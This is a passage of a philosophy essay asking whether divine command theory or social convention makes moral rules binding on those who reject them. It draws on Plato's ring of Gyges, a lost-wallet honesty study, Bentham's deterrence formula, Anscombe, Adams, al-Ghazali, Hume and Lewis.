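# Divine Law, Social Convention and the Enforcement of Morality

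## What would it take to make morality secure against someone who rejects it?

One old view in ethics is that God commands moral rules. Another is that people make them, by agreeing how to treat one another or by slowly forming habits that everybody comes to expect. Defenders of the two views have argued about which is true and which makes morality more secure. Religious writers have worried that anyone strong enough to ignore a man-made rule will ignore it. Their critics have replied that a command from God does not restrain someone who does not believe in God.

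Both complaints concern a defier, someone who knows what the rule is and breaks or rejects it anyway. One might suspect that a defier hardly cares where the rule came from and is deterred, if at all, by the prospect of being caught and punished. Testing that suspicion requires distinguishing several things that people conflate when they call a morality "secure".

### Four things a rule can have

Suppose a man finds a wallet on an empty street, with money and the owner's address inside. The rule is that he should return it.

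The grounding of that rule is whatever makes it true or valid, such as God's command or human agreement. Its authority is its claim to apply to the finder whether or not he accepts it. Motivation is what moves him to follow it, such as sympathy for the owner, habit or fear. Enforcement requires somebody who can both detect a breach and penalise it. A sanction is a penalty or reward attached to the rule, and it may come from God, the law, other people or the finder's own conscience.

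Grounding, authority, motivation and enforcement can each occur without the other three. If the people of a village agree to return one another's wallets, their agreement grounds the rule, but only for those who joined. A traveller who finds a wallet there isn't bound by the rule, feels no pull towards it and isn't being watched. Authority alone is like an old sign ordering anyone who finds property to surrender it to the stationmaster, on a railway that closed decades ago. The order is still addressed to everyone who reads it, but nothing makes it valid any longer. Motivation can occur alone because, even if no moral rule were true, someone who found a wallet might feel sick at the thought of keeping the money and walk two miles to return it. Enforcement occurs alone if a gangster decides that every wallet on his street belongs to him and watches the street through a hidden camera. Someone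 who knows nothing of this and takes a wallet he finds there is beaten the next day, though nobody would say he had wronged the gangster.

Authority and enforcement are the two that people most often merge. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal theorist, did so deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* quotes him using the word "duty" for "the chance of incurring the evil", meaning the penalty. By that definition alone, the man on the empty street has hardly any duty to return the wallet. H.L.A. Hart, the twentieth-century philosopher of law, attacked theories of this kind, and the entry concludes that none of the older versions survived his criticism, though a later edition notes an attempt by Schauer in 2015 to rebuild the approach. The distinction between authority and enforcement also applies when the enforcer is God. The Stanford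 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) treats the standing to hold someone accountable as an entitlement, separate from whether the party who has it would be effective "in keeping others in line". A being with unlimited power to punish could still owe us a justification for its right to use that power.

For dealing with people who defy morality, it is useful to define a rule's security practically, as how reliably people who want to break the rule still follow it. A rule could have an impeccable basis and still be insecure in this sense.

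### God's command and human agreement

Divine command theory holds that moral obligations consist in, or depend on, what God commands. Philosophers also call this family of views theological voluntarism, because some versions appeal to God's will rather than his commands. Several of its best-known recent defenders, including Robert Adams, apply it only to obligation (what people must and must not do) and explain goodness some other way. That restriction helps with Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro*: do the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or is it holy because they love it? The first answer makes the standard independent of the gods, and the second seems to imply that they could have picked anything. The restricted theory applies the second answer to obligation but allows God to have reasons for his commands, for instance that they are loving or just.

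A convention is a rule that holds in a group because its members expect it of one another and mostly follow it. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on, and theories of convention try to extend the idea to promises and property. One of the oldest attempts to derive justice from human agreement is in Book II of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon, Plato's brother, sets out what he says most people believe. On this view, doing wrong is naturally good for the wrongdoer, but suffering wrong is bad, and the harm outweighs the gain. People who have experienced both, and cannot do wrong without also suffering it, therefore make a compact to do neither. They call what the compact requires justice, and they accept it as a compromise between wronging others with impunity, which they would prefer, and being wronged with no means of revenge, which they dread.

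Glaucon himself points out the weakness in this. The compact suits people too weak to do without it. Someone who could do wrong safely would never agree to it, because "he would be mad" to do so.

### The ring of Gyges

Glaucon tells a story to show what that kind of power does to a person. An ancestor of Gyges the Lydian, a shepherd in the king's service, climbed into a chasm opened by an earthquake and took a gold ring from a corpse he found there. Later, at the shepherds' monthly meeting, he happened to turn the ring's setting towards his palm and became invisible, and the others began to talk about him as if he had left. When he turned it back, they could see him again. After testing the ring a few more times, he got himself made one of the messengers to the court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom.

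Glaucon imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust one. He claims that nobody has a strong enough will to leave other people's goods alone when he could take them from the market without risk, so the two men would end up doing the same things. He concludes that people are just only under constraint. He adds that we would think anyone who owned the ring and did no wrong a great fool, though we would praise him in front of one another for fear of being wronged ourselves.

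The story has lasted as a test because the ring removes only detection by other people. The rule keeps whatever ground and authority it had, and what the wearer does next depends on his motives. As an argument, though, the story is only a prediction. Glaucon has no evidence for it, and he says he does not believe the theory he is presenting.

There is now some evidence of how people behave when they could keep someone else's property with little risk of being caught. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants turned in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant handed an employee a transparent card case, said it had been lying in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left without giving contact details. The standard case held a key, a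 grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger.

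Glaucon would have predicted the opposite, as did most of the 299 non-experts whom the researchers asked to guess the American results. On average, they expected the return rate to fall from 73% to 55% as the wallets held more money. Security cameras, bystanders and differences between states' lost-property laws explained little of the pattern. Cohn and colleagues attribute it partly to concern for the owner, since wallets with a key in them were returned 9.2 percentage points more often than the same wallets without one. They attribute it partly also to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, which grows with the sum.

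This is a gentler test than Glaucon's ring, because a stranger handed these employees the wallet face to face at their workplace, and some may have felt answerable for it. Still, Glaucon's claim that "no one" would stay just looks false by a wide margin. Part of his case survives, because employees sent no message about roughly 49% of the wallets with money (some of that is surely laziness), and the average reporting rate was as low as 14% in one country. A rule that works on only half the people who could safely rob you provides little practical security.

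The ring hides its wearer from people but not from the gods. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus imagines how a clever young man would reason about them. If there are no gods, or if they take no interest in human affairs, he has no need to hide from them. If they exist and do take an interest, everything known about them comes from the poets and the traditional stories, which also say that sacrifices and prayers can change the gods' minds. He concludes that the sensible course is to steal and use some of the proceeds to pay for the sacrifices.

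Adeimantus asks Socrates to prove that injustice harms the person who commits it, because people who had learned this from childhood would not need to guard against one another. Each would be "his own best guardian". This is close to what is now called an internalised norm, a rule that a person follows for its own sake and not to avoid a penalty, though the people Adeimantus describes would still fear living with a ruined soul.

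### Five kinds of defier

Defiers differ in what has failed to reach them, and so in what it would take to get the wallet back.

The sceptic denies that the rule exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) applies the name to doubts about moral knowledge, moral truth, moral facts and reasons to be moral. The philosopher J.L. Mackie held a blunt version, the error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that, for Mackie, moral talk is rather like talk about unicorns, in that people mean something definite by it but the thing they mean does not exist. Answering this sort of sceptic requires an argument about what grounds morality. Even that may not help, since someone can accept that all obligation would have to come from God, believe that there is no God, and conclude that nothing is obligatory, though he may still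 return a lost wallet out of kindness.

The amoralist agrees that keeping the wallet is wrong and does not care. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person could exist. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always motivates at least somewhat, so the apparent amoralist either does not grasp the concept of wrongness or is using the word "wrong" in what R.M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong". Externalists think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and, as Bromwich (2013) describes the debate, they point to psychopaths and people with depression. The dispute makes little difference to the wallet's owner, because the man who kept it still has it even if the internalists are right that he never really judged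 it wrong.

A reader of AskPhilosophers asked why a man should not kill several innocent people if he could profit from it without being caught, harming his reputation or feeling remorse. Smith (2011) answered from Aristotle and Kant. For Aristotle, wrongdoing breeds habits that are bad for human beings, so asking "why should I be moral?" amounts to asking why one should want to do well as a human being. For Kant, it amounts to asking why one should be rational. Smith thinks the answers to both questions are self-evident, but the second is less settled. *Supplement to Moral Skepticism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2024) describes a position on which neither choice is irrational when self-interest and morality conflict. Someone who rejects morality could also lose the argument and be as indifferent to being irrational as he is to being wrong, so securing morality against him would take a consequence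 he already cares about.

The opportunist follows the rule when someone is watching and breaks it when he is safe. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man is the extreme case. He is a skilled craftsman who knows which crimes he can get away with, and he has an excellent reputation, with money, friends and a persuasive tongue in case something goes wrong. He hands in a lost wallet when a policeman is watching, so an observer can learn nothing about him from his good conduct in public. To be deterred, he needs a reason to think that somebody may be watching even when nobody seems to be.

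The weak-willed person accepts the rule and wants to keep it, but pockets the money because the rent is due. Internalists allow for him as readily as externalists do, since he has a motive to do right but a stronger one outweighs it. Further argument won't help him, and a heavy penalty some years away may not either. A smaller temptation would help, or a consequence close enough for him to feel while he is deciding.

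The rebel, like Milton's Satan, admits that the lawgiver exists and gave the law, but refuses to obey. He disputes the lawgiver's authority, and he has a respectable point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voluntarism grants that it is "not perfectly obvious" why God would have the standing to hold people accountable, and leaves the theorists who rely on that standing to explain it. A good enough explanation might persuade the rebel. Threats are less suited to him than to the opportunist, because he objects to giving in to them.

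### When a threat is enough

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), worked out what a threat has to do to succeed. His first rule is that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. If it falls short, and no other motive steps in, the offence goes ahead and the punishment is so much suffering thrown away. But the profit is usually certain and immediate while the punishment is neither, so whatever the punishment lacks in certainty or nearness it has to make up in size. In modern shorthand, a self-interested agent complies when

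G < C × P × D × S

- G is the gain from breaking the rule. In *The Rationale of Punishment* Bentham counts every advantage, "real or apparent", that served as a motive, so spite and excitement go in along with the cash.
- C is the agent's confidence that an enforcer exists at all, between 0 and 1. Bentham, writing about human courts, had no use for it, since nobody doubts that there are magistrates. With gods it matters a great deal.
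- P is the chance that the enforcer, if there is one, catches and punishes the agent.
- D is the discount for delay. It is 1 for a penalty that falls at once and shrinks towards 0 the later the penalty comes.
- S is the severity of the penalty, meaning how bad it would be for this agent, in the same units as G.

All of these are quantities as the agent sees them. A camera that he has not noticed adds nothing to P.

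Suppose the wallet holds $100, and the finder is sure that the police exist (C = 1), thinks they have a one in twenty chance of catching him (P = 0.05) and discounts a fine some months away (D = 0.9). The fine must then be worse for him than losing about $2,200 to outweigh the money. A god who sees everything and always punishes raises P to 1. But the penalty comes after death, so D might be 0.01, and C might be 0.1 for a half-hearted believer, in which case the severity (S) must exceed $100,000. These numbers are invented, but the factors multiply whatever their values, so if any one of them is zero, there is no deterrent. The ring makes P zero for human enforcers, and a firm atheist's C is zero for God. Greater severity can't make up for either. Adeimantus's young man lowers both C and P, since he doubts that the gods exist and plans to buy them off if they do.

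The obvious religious reply is to make S enormous. If the punishment is endless, the right-hand side becomes infinite for anyone who puts the other factors above zero, so even someone with the faintest belief should never steal anything, however small. Believers do steal, so either they expect forgiveness or they are not weighing things up in this way.

Bentham answered the objection that passion does not calculate by insisting that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and he would not make an exception even for a madman. He offers no evidence for this, and the weak-willed person is a problem for it. He is more plausible when he says that people calculate most where money is at stake. Yet the wallets held money, and people were more honest when G was larger. The condition is consistent with that result if conscience counts as an enforcer. For anyone who has a conscience, C,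 P and D are all close to 1, because he cannot hide from himself and judges himself at once, and the penalty seems to become more severe as the sum grows. The man in the AskPhilosophers case feels no remorse, so the term for conscience is missing in his case.

Bentham knew that the law was only one of several sanctions, and that the others could be a powerful help. But he thought their force was "never determinate enough to be depended upon", and advised the legislator to set punishments as if the other sanctions would not help at all. This is sound planning against an amoralist or an opportunist. It works much less well against the rebel, who counts the refusal itself as part of the gain. A heavier threat raises S, but it may also raise G by making defiance seem more admirable to him.

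## Does God's command bind someone who rejects God?

Threats work badly on someone who rejects God, but defenders of divine command theory hold that God's command still has authority over him. On their view, he is in the wrong even if nobody ever makes him regret it. Some philosophers go further and think that no moral obligation would have authority over anyone without a divine lawgiver.

### A word that outlived its law

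The best-known case for that stronger view comes from the English Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) begins with the ordinary "ought", as in "this machine ought to be oiled", which means only that the machine runs badly without oil. When people say that a man ought not to steal, they usually mean something more, a sort of verdict on him, like "guilty" in a court. Aristotle could call a man unjust or a scoundrel, but he had no term like "illicit" that covered every wrong act. On Anscombe's account, that idea came in with Christianity, which took its ethics from the Torah and so thought of virtue as something God's law required. (The Stoics had a similar view.) Over many centuries, "ought" came to mean "is obliged", in the way a law obliges. People later gave up the idea of a divine lawgiver but kept using "ought" in this sense.

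Anscombe imagines that people had abolished criminal law and the criminal courts, and forgotten both, but still had the notion "criminal". A philosopher who came across it might decide that the word got its sense from some special feeling. She thinks that David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, was in that position with "obligation". She says the moral "ought" has become "a word of mere mesmeric force", and she advises people who do not believe in divine law to drop it and say "unjust" or "untruthful" instead. The man who keeps the wallet is certainly dishonest. But she adds that this fact will not affect what anyone does unless he wants to commit injustice or to avoid it, so the new vocabulary gives the amoralist no new reason to act justly.

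Anscombe does not try to show that God exists, so her argument is conditional. Njoroge (2018) points out that it needs two claims: that obligation makes no sense without a lawgiver, and that human beings are not adequate lawgivers. Anscombe argues for the second only briefly. She dismisses social norms because a society can have appalling ones, and she considers Kant's idea of legislating for oneself no better than calling each decision a majority vote, always carried by 1–0. Stern (2014), in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*, doubts that she would claim to have covered every possibility.

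Her comparison of contracts and laws matters most for someone who rejects God. She thinks it is not reasonable to say that someone has entered a contract without knowing it, but "you can be subject to a law that you do not acknowledge". If God has made such a law, it still binds someone who refuses to recognise it. She says less about why a command from God should matter to the person who receives it.

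### Obligation as a demand from somebody

Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, tries to explain this by starting with the demands that people make of one another. He asks what motivates us to keep a promise. Most of us think we should sometimes keep one even when it will do no good, so good results can't be what moves us. Saying that we keep it because that is right doesn't help much either. Adams quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who complained that such a motive, with no further reason behind it, "resembles a preference for tea rather than coffee".

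Adams suggests that having an obligation consists in another person or a group requiring something of you in a certain way. One reason to comply is fear of punishment. He agrees that this fear helps to sustain morality, but he sets it aside to look for other reasons. A man who visits his mother because she asked him to may be neither afraid of her nor trying to stay on good terms. He values her, and visiting is a way of expressing that.

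Four things affect how strongly a demand of this kind moves a person:

- Somebody actually makes it. The demand may be an unspoken expectation, but it has to be real. Adams doubts that he cares very much what an ideal community would ask of him if there were one.
- The person values his relationship with whoever makes it. A good deal depends on how they treat him, and someone whose community neglects or despises him will be much less inclined to do as it asks.
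- He admires them. A demand from someone foolish or ill-informed carries less weight.
- The demand itself appeals to him, or at any rate does not disgust him.

Adams argues that God satisfies all four and is a better final standard than any actual human society. Believers see themselves as having a relationship with a creator who loves them and has made a covenant with them. They think he is just and understands them and their situation completely, and they do not believe he demands cruelty for its own sake. God has also actually issued his commands. Adams needs this to be true because he thinks a loving God could have commanded differently, for instance about euthanasia. He therefore identifies moral obligation with what a loving God actually requires.

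Van den Beld (2006), in *Human Rights, Moral Obligations, and Divine Commands*, describes a man who acted from this kind of motive. A father of five in the Netherlands during the Second World War agreed to shelter a Jewish girl from deportation, at great danger to himself and his family. He felt deep concern for her, and his wife had liked her at first sight, but according to van den Beld he took her in because he believed that God, whom he loved and trusted, required it. He was not afraid of divine punishment, and every penalty that other people could impose was a reason to turn her away.

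### What the theory offers a rebel

Suppose the rebel receives the same command as the father, who already loved God. The rebel agrees that God has issued it, but he puts no value on the relationship, thinks God a tyrant and finds the demand humiliating. The fact that the demand is real doesn't motivate him, because a real demand from somebody you despise is only an annoyance. Everything on Adams's list motivates people through what they themselves value, so it gives no motive to someone thoroughly alienated from God. It gives the most motive to the weak-willed believer, who has the right attachments and may only need reminding of them.

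On Adams's theory, God's command binds even someone who rejects God, because an act is morally wrong if a loving God has forbidden it, whatever the person who does it thinks of God. Adams holds that guilt does not depend on the person's own view either. He thinks it consists largely in estrangement from someone who is understandably angry with you, which would explain why a friend's forgiveness can end it. But he also calls it "an objective moral condition", and other people may be right to see it in someone who does not see it in himself. Someone who rejects God and wants no forgiveness can therefore be guilty without being troubled by it.

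Adams has some sympathy with alienated people. He says much antisocial behaviour is part of a conflict in which "society was the first offender", although he would not excuse it from blame. A rebel might say the same of God. If he were right and God were cruel, God's commands would not be moral obligations on this theory, because only a loving God's commands count. If he is wrong, they bind him whatever he thinks of God, though his opinion will greatly affect whether he obeys them.

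In *God and Moral Obligation*, a review of the philosopher C. Stephen Evans's 2013 book of the same name, Cuneo expects a "robust" account of obligation to show that obligations are objective, that they override other reasons, and that something about them explains why we should care. Adams offers an explanation of why people should care, but practical security depends on whether they actually do.

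### Why obey God at all?

The rebel may also ask what obliges him to obey God. Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher whom Stern quotes, posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks a ruler can create the duty to obey him by making a law. If people were already obliged to obey, the law is pointless. If they were not, it cannot oblige them, because they have no obligation yet to do what this ruler commands. Cudworth was attacking Thomas Hobbes, but the dilemma applies equally when the ruler is God. Leibniz brought a similar charge against Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist who derived all obligation from a superior's command and yet held that a superior needs a just cause for his power over us.

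Anscombe thinks the question is confused. She says that obligation exists only inside a system of law, as rules oblige in a game, and that asking whether we are obliged to accept divine law is like asking for a verdict on whether to accept verdicts. A chess player can't sensibly ask whether the rules of chess oblige him to follow them, but he can ask why he should play. Someone who rejects God is asking something more like the second question, which Anscombe's argument doesn't answer.

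Adams concedes that God's commands can't explain every kind of obligation, since the idea of a command already contains the idea of an obligation. He therefore begins with a "pre-moral" kind, which a sociologist could describe without approving of it. In this sense even Adolf Eichmann had a duty to arrange the transport of Jews to the extermination camps, because his superiors required it and would have been angry if he had failed. That duty had no moral force. Adams thinks an obligation becomes fully moral when it comes from a loving God, and that God's being loving and just doesn't depend on his having commanded anything. "Just" here means roughly what it means in a courtroom, where a just judge punishes people only for what they have done.

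Adams's account is therefore no longer circular, though the command's authority now rests on God's character. Adams doesn't need to identify an earlier obligation that requires the rebel to obey. But if the rebel wants a reason to obey, Adams can only point to what God is like and hope that he comes to see it.

Stern draws another answer from Anscombe's interest in the virtues. Pufendorf had argued that we are obliged to obey God out of gratitude for our existence. Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, objects that this duty of gratitude would have to exist before any command, and that if one duty can exist without a command, the others presumably can too. Stern replies that ingratitude can be bad without breaching a duty. Someone who ignores a God who has done everything for him is churlish and haughty, like a child who ignores devoted parents, and these are faults of character even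 if no law forbids them. God has authority because disobeying him would show such faults, and this authority allows his commands to create obligations. Stern adds that God must himself be virtuous for this to work, since a villain can do us favours without earning the right to give us orders.

The appeal to gratitude answers the regress better than the comparison with games does, because it identifies a fault in the rebel that doesn't depend on the law he rejects. But it is unlikely to persuade him to obey. Milton's Satan, for example, admits that he owed God gratitude but complains that it was a burden to keep giving it.

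### The unbeliever who hears no command

Morriston (2009), in *The moral obligations of reasonable non-believers*, argued that honest atheists pose a serious problem for Adams because, unlike the rebel, they don't know that God has spoken. A command is something that one person tells another. A woman who has thought carefully and reasonably concluded that God doesn't exist has not heard God tell her anything, yet she has moral obligations and often knows perfectly well what they are. Morriston imagines a note asking you to leave your car unlocked with the key in the ignition. If it came from your spouse, you might have an obligation to do it, but you clearly have none if the note is unsigned and you don't recognise the handwriting.

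Peoples, in *The Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Ethics*, replies that people need "knowledge of the command, not knowledge about the command". A driver who doesn't realise that the red object in front of her is a stop sign still knows what to do if she can tell that it requires her to stop. God might similarly use conscience to let people know that murder is wrong, even if they don't know what conscience is or who gave it to them.

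Evans likewise separates recognising an obligation from being able to explain it. Danaher's *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory* quotes Evans's example of a hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran. The hiker sees a sign forbidding him to leave the path and then hears the same order over loudspeakers. He can't tell whether the order comes from one of the governments or from a private landowner, but he can reasonably believe that he has an obligation to stay on the path.

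Danaher is not persuaded, because the hiker knows that somebody controls the land and may have good reason to give orders about it. An atheist who feels a pang of conscience doesn't think anybody is giving her orders. Danaher compares her to a shopper looking for organic food, who can recognise food by sight but needs a label to know whether it is organic. If an obligation is moral only when God has issued it, the atheist can't recognise it as moral without knowing its source. Allowing, say, a 10% chance that her conscience comes from God doesn't help much, because it might come from some other supernatural being, such as a devil, and obeying could then be a grave mistake. Danaher concludes that, on divine command theory, reasonable unbelievers have no moral obligations.

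Organic food without a label is still organic, so the food example shows at most that the atheist can't identify her obligations as moral, not that she has none. Danaher notices the difference and answers that an obligation, unlike food, does not exist until God has successfully communicated it, including its source. But Peoples denies that the source has to be included. Anscombe reports an older view that favors Peoples's position, that God makes natural law known to every grown person through the knowledge of good and evil. Adams wrote in a later book that the intended audience must be able to understand the sign "as conveying the intended command". Peoples takes this to mean that the audience must grasp what the command requires, while Danaher takes it to mean that they must grasp that it is a command.

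A believer could avoid the dispute by denying that God has to communicate. Philip Quinn, another defender of divine command theory, held that God's will causes acts to be right or wrong, and that people may learn which acts are right without knowing the cause. According to Peoples, Morriston accepts that on this type of theory, people can know right from wrong without knowing anything about God. But the theory then doesn't require anyone to have ever addressed a demand to the atheist, and Adams relied on real demands to explain why obligations motivate people.

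Even if Peoples is right, God's command gives the atheist no motive. Peoples grants that she may be unaware of the most important reason for acting morally, her relationship with her creator. If she returns the wallet, she does it for some other reason. Oddly, a theory of this kind has more trouble showing that the command binds her than showing that it binds the rebel.

### Does God have to share his authority?

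Beyond his objection about gratitude, Darwall tries to reverse Anscombe's argument, in steps that Stern sets out. If God had only power over us, obeying him would be mere prudence, so his authority must be legitimate. But a legitimate authority holds people responsible, and must therefore suppose that they can accept its demands and blame themselves when they fall short. Darwall says that to blame yourself is to exercise authority over yourself. He concludes that people already have the standing to make demands of themselves and one another, and that morality is a system of accountability among equals that does not need God.

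Stern accepts that anyone who recognises God's authority must regard himself as blameworthy for defying it, but he denies that blaming amounts to making law. When a sergeant orders her platoon to do twenty push-ups every morning, she gives the soldiers a new reason to do them. If one refuses, the rest can blame him, but they are responding to a reason he already had, and none of them could have given the order. Darwall himself says that blame presupposes reasons and does not create them. So it seems that people could be fully entitled to blame a rebel for breaking God's law without being able to make such a law themselves.

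Stern also asks what makes self-blame legitimate, since some of it is only neurotic self-repression. The natural answer is that it is legitimate when you have done something wrong. But then right and wrong existed before anyone blamed or commanded anybody, which is as awkward for Darwall as for Pufendorf. A believer can accept this by holding, as the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez did, that some acts are right before God commands them and become obligatory when he does.

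Stern's reply shows that believers need not give up God as the lawgiver. But the step he grants affects people who defy God. The rebel remains accountable because he could blame himself but refuses to. The man in the AskPhilosophers question, who would feel no remorse after killing several people, is a harder case. If accountability requires the ability to blame oneself, and this man truly lacks it, he may fall outside God's authority and everyone else's.

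### Putting the penalty into the obligation

Adams and Darwall both try to keep obligation separate from the fear of punishment. Al-Ghazali (1058–1111), a Muslim theologian and jurist, instead made harm part of the meaning of "obligatory". He defined an obligatory act as one "the refraining from which leads to definite harm" (quoted in Moad 2021, *Al-Ghazali's Ethics and Natural Law Theory*). People learn about harm in the next life from revelation, but they can work out harm in this life by reason, as when a starving man finds bread and it is obligatory for him to eat. Al-Ghazali himself reserves the word for cases of harm in the next life, but he does not object to the wider usage.

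Al-Ghazali was arguing against the Mu'tazila, a school of theologians who held that reason alone makes some acts obligatory, including thanking a benefactor. He asks what good it would do to thank God. He sees no benefit in this life, and we can know of a reward in the next only through revelation. His opponents answer that God might punish ingratitude, so reason requires us to take the safer path. Al-Ghazali replies that we use reason only to see which path is safer, and that we take it because everyone is created with a disposition to love himself and to dislike what is unpleasant. If he is right, gratitude cannot oblige anyone without the prospect of some benefit or harm, and Stern cannot use it to end the regress.

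George Hourani read al-Ghazali as a "theistic subjectivist", for whom "right" means only what God wills. Moad thinks that the definition by harm counts against this reading, because it can be an objective fact that an act will lead to harm even if God decided that it would. He compares this to having a gun held to your head, where the gunman decides whether to shoot but the danger to you is a fact.

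The gunman is also a problem for the definition. In the wide sense of "obligatory", it is obligatory to obey him and to leave alone any wallet that the gangster with the hidden camera has claimed. John Austin's account of duty as the chance of incurring a penalty has much the same result. Al-Ghazali can reserve the religious sense of "obligatory" for harms in the next life. God then differs from the gangster in where the harm falls and how people find out about it, but neither difference obviously gives anyone the right to command.

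In return, this definition supplies a motive that even an alienated person is likely to have. A rebel may care nothing for God or anyone else, but he presumably doesn't want to suffer. The motive doesn't move an atheist, though by this definition he is still obliged to return the wallet if he will suffer in the next life for keeping it. Whether the prospect of hell restrains people who believe in it is an empirical question. A rebel might also prefer hell to submission. Moad says that al-Ghazali would call such a rebel mistaken about his own purpose. Perhaps he is, but he would have to be persuaded of that before it changed what he did.

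## Does human agreement bind someone who rejects it?

Basing morality on human agreement avoids the problem of the unbeliever, since nobody doubts that other people exist and make demands. But if morality is a contract, a person who never agreed to it seems free to ignore it, and Anscombe thought it unreasonable to say that someone had entered a contract without knowing it.

### Two men in a boat

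Hume avoided this difficulty by denying that the agreement is a contract. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he begins with why people need rules about property. Nobody can rob us of the satisfactions of our own minds, and someone who injures our bodies gains no use of them. But other people can take our possessions and enjoy them undiminished, and there are never enough for everyone. Natural affection doesn't solve the problem, because people care most about themselves, then about family and friends, and least about strangers. They even blame a man who puts a stranger before his family. If anything, untaught moral feeling would lead a man who found a wallet to take the money home to his children.

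The remedy is a convention of leaving one another's possessions alone. Hume defines a convention as "a general sense of common interest" that people express to one another. I see that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone provided you leave mine alone, you see the same, and we both act on it. Hume compares this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. He thinks languages and money arose in the same gradual way. The convention about possessions could not have started with a promise, because promising is itself a convention.

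On this account, property, rights and obligations exist only once the convention does, and Hume says that anyone who uses those ideas to explain where justice came from commits "a very gross fallacy". He doesn't conclude that people were allowed to steal before the convention, because without property there was nothing to steal.

Hume then distinguishes a natural obligation to be just from a moral one. The natural obligation is self-interest. A single just act can do harm, as when a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", but everyone gains from the system of justice as a whole. People see this easily in a small group but lose sight of it in a nation, where the disorder that follows each breach is harder to notice. The moral obligation is a feeling of approval or blame. We dislike injustice even when it is too far away to affect us, because we sympathise with the victims,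 and we come to judge ourselves by the same standard. Parents and politicians strengthen this feeling, and so does concern for reputation.

Hume admits that this sympathy is "too weak to controul our passions", but strong enough to shape what we approve of. Someone who lacks the feeling has only self-interest to guide him, like the "sensible knave" in Hume's later work. His neighbours can still condemn him, because their disapproval doesn't depend on his sharing it.

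### When a habit becomes an obligation

The American philosopher David Lewis made Hume's idea precise in his 1969 book *Convention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if these five things are true, and if everyone knows that they are, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on:

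- Everyone conforms to it.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
- There is some alternative that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. Suppose two drivers, A and B, are approaching each other, and each counts passing safely as 1 and crashing as 0. In each pair of results, A's comes first.

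| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but once everyone has settled on one side, nobody gains by switching alone. An amoralist therefore keeps to that side as carefully as anyone else.

Returning wallets is different. Suppose two neighbours each find the other's wallet. Each wallet is worth 3 to its owner, who needs the cards and the key, and 2 to the finder.

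| | B returns it | B keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns it** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps it** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do better if both return the wallets than if both keep them, but each does better by keeping the one he found, whatever the other does. Each would like everyone except himself to conform, which violates Lewis's fourth condition. Robert Sugden, an economist, is one of several critics who conclude that conventions need not solve coordination problems. One of his examples is a rule of fighting for whatever you already hold and giving way over whatever somebody else holds. People may settle on this rule if a fight would cost more than the thing is worth, though each of them would prefer the others always to give way. (Applied strictly, it favours the man who has just picked up the wallet.)

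Even if everyone wants to follow a convention, it takes a further argument to show that anyone ought to. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who conforms does what both he and others prefer, and other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both preferences. If he doesn't conform, others will distrust or reproach him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that a tendency is not enough, since rational people could follow a convention of Lewis's kind without regarding it as a norm or penalising anyone. Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, also describes these conventions as intrinsically non-normative, and argues from empirical data that Lewis's theory misses important features of real conventions.

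Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, traces the "ought" in Lewis's argument to instrumental rationality (doing what gets you what you want) and to a moral principle that we should, other things being equal, do what other people prefer. The convention doesn't supply that principle, so Cudworth's dilemma about rulers and laws applies here too. If people already have a duty to consider others, a convention only settles how to carry it out, as the rule of the road settles how drivers avoid killing anyone. Without such a duty, nothing in Lewis's argument obliges an amoralist who would benefit from breaking the convention.

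### Outside the agreement

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, accepts that result for one class of moral judgment. Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", holds that morality arises when members of a group each intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. He compares "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is simply large. He thinks it likewise makes no sense to ask whether it was wrong of someone to do something, apart from any agreement.

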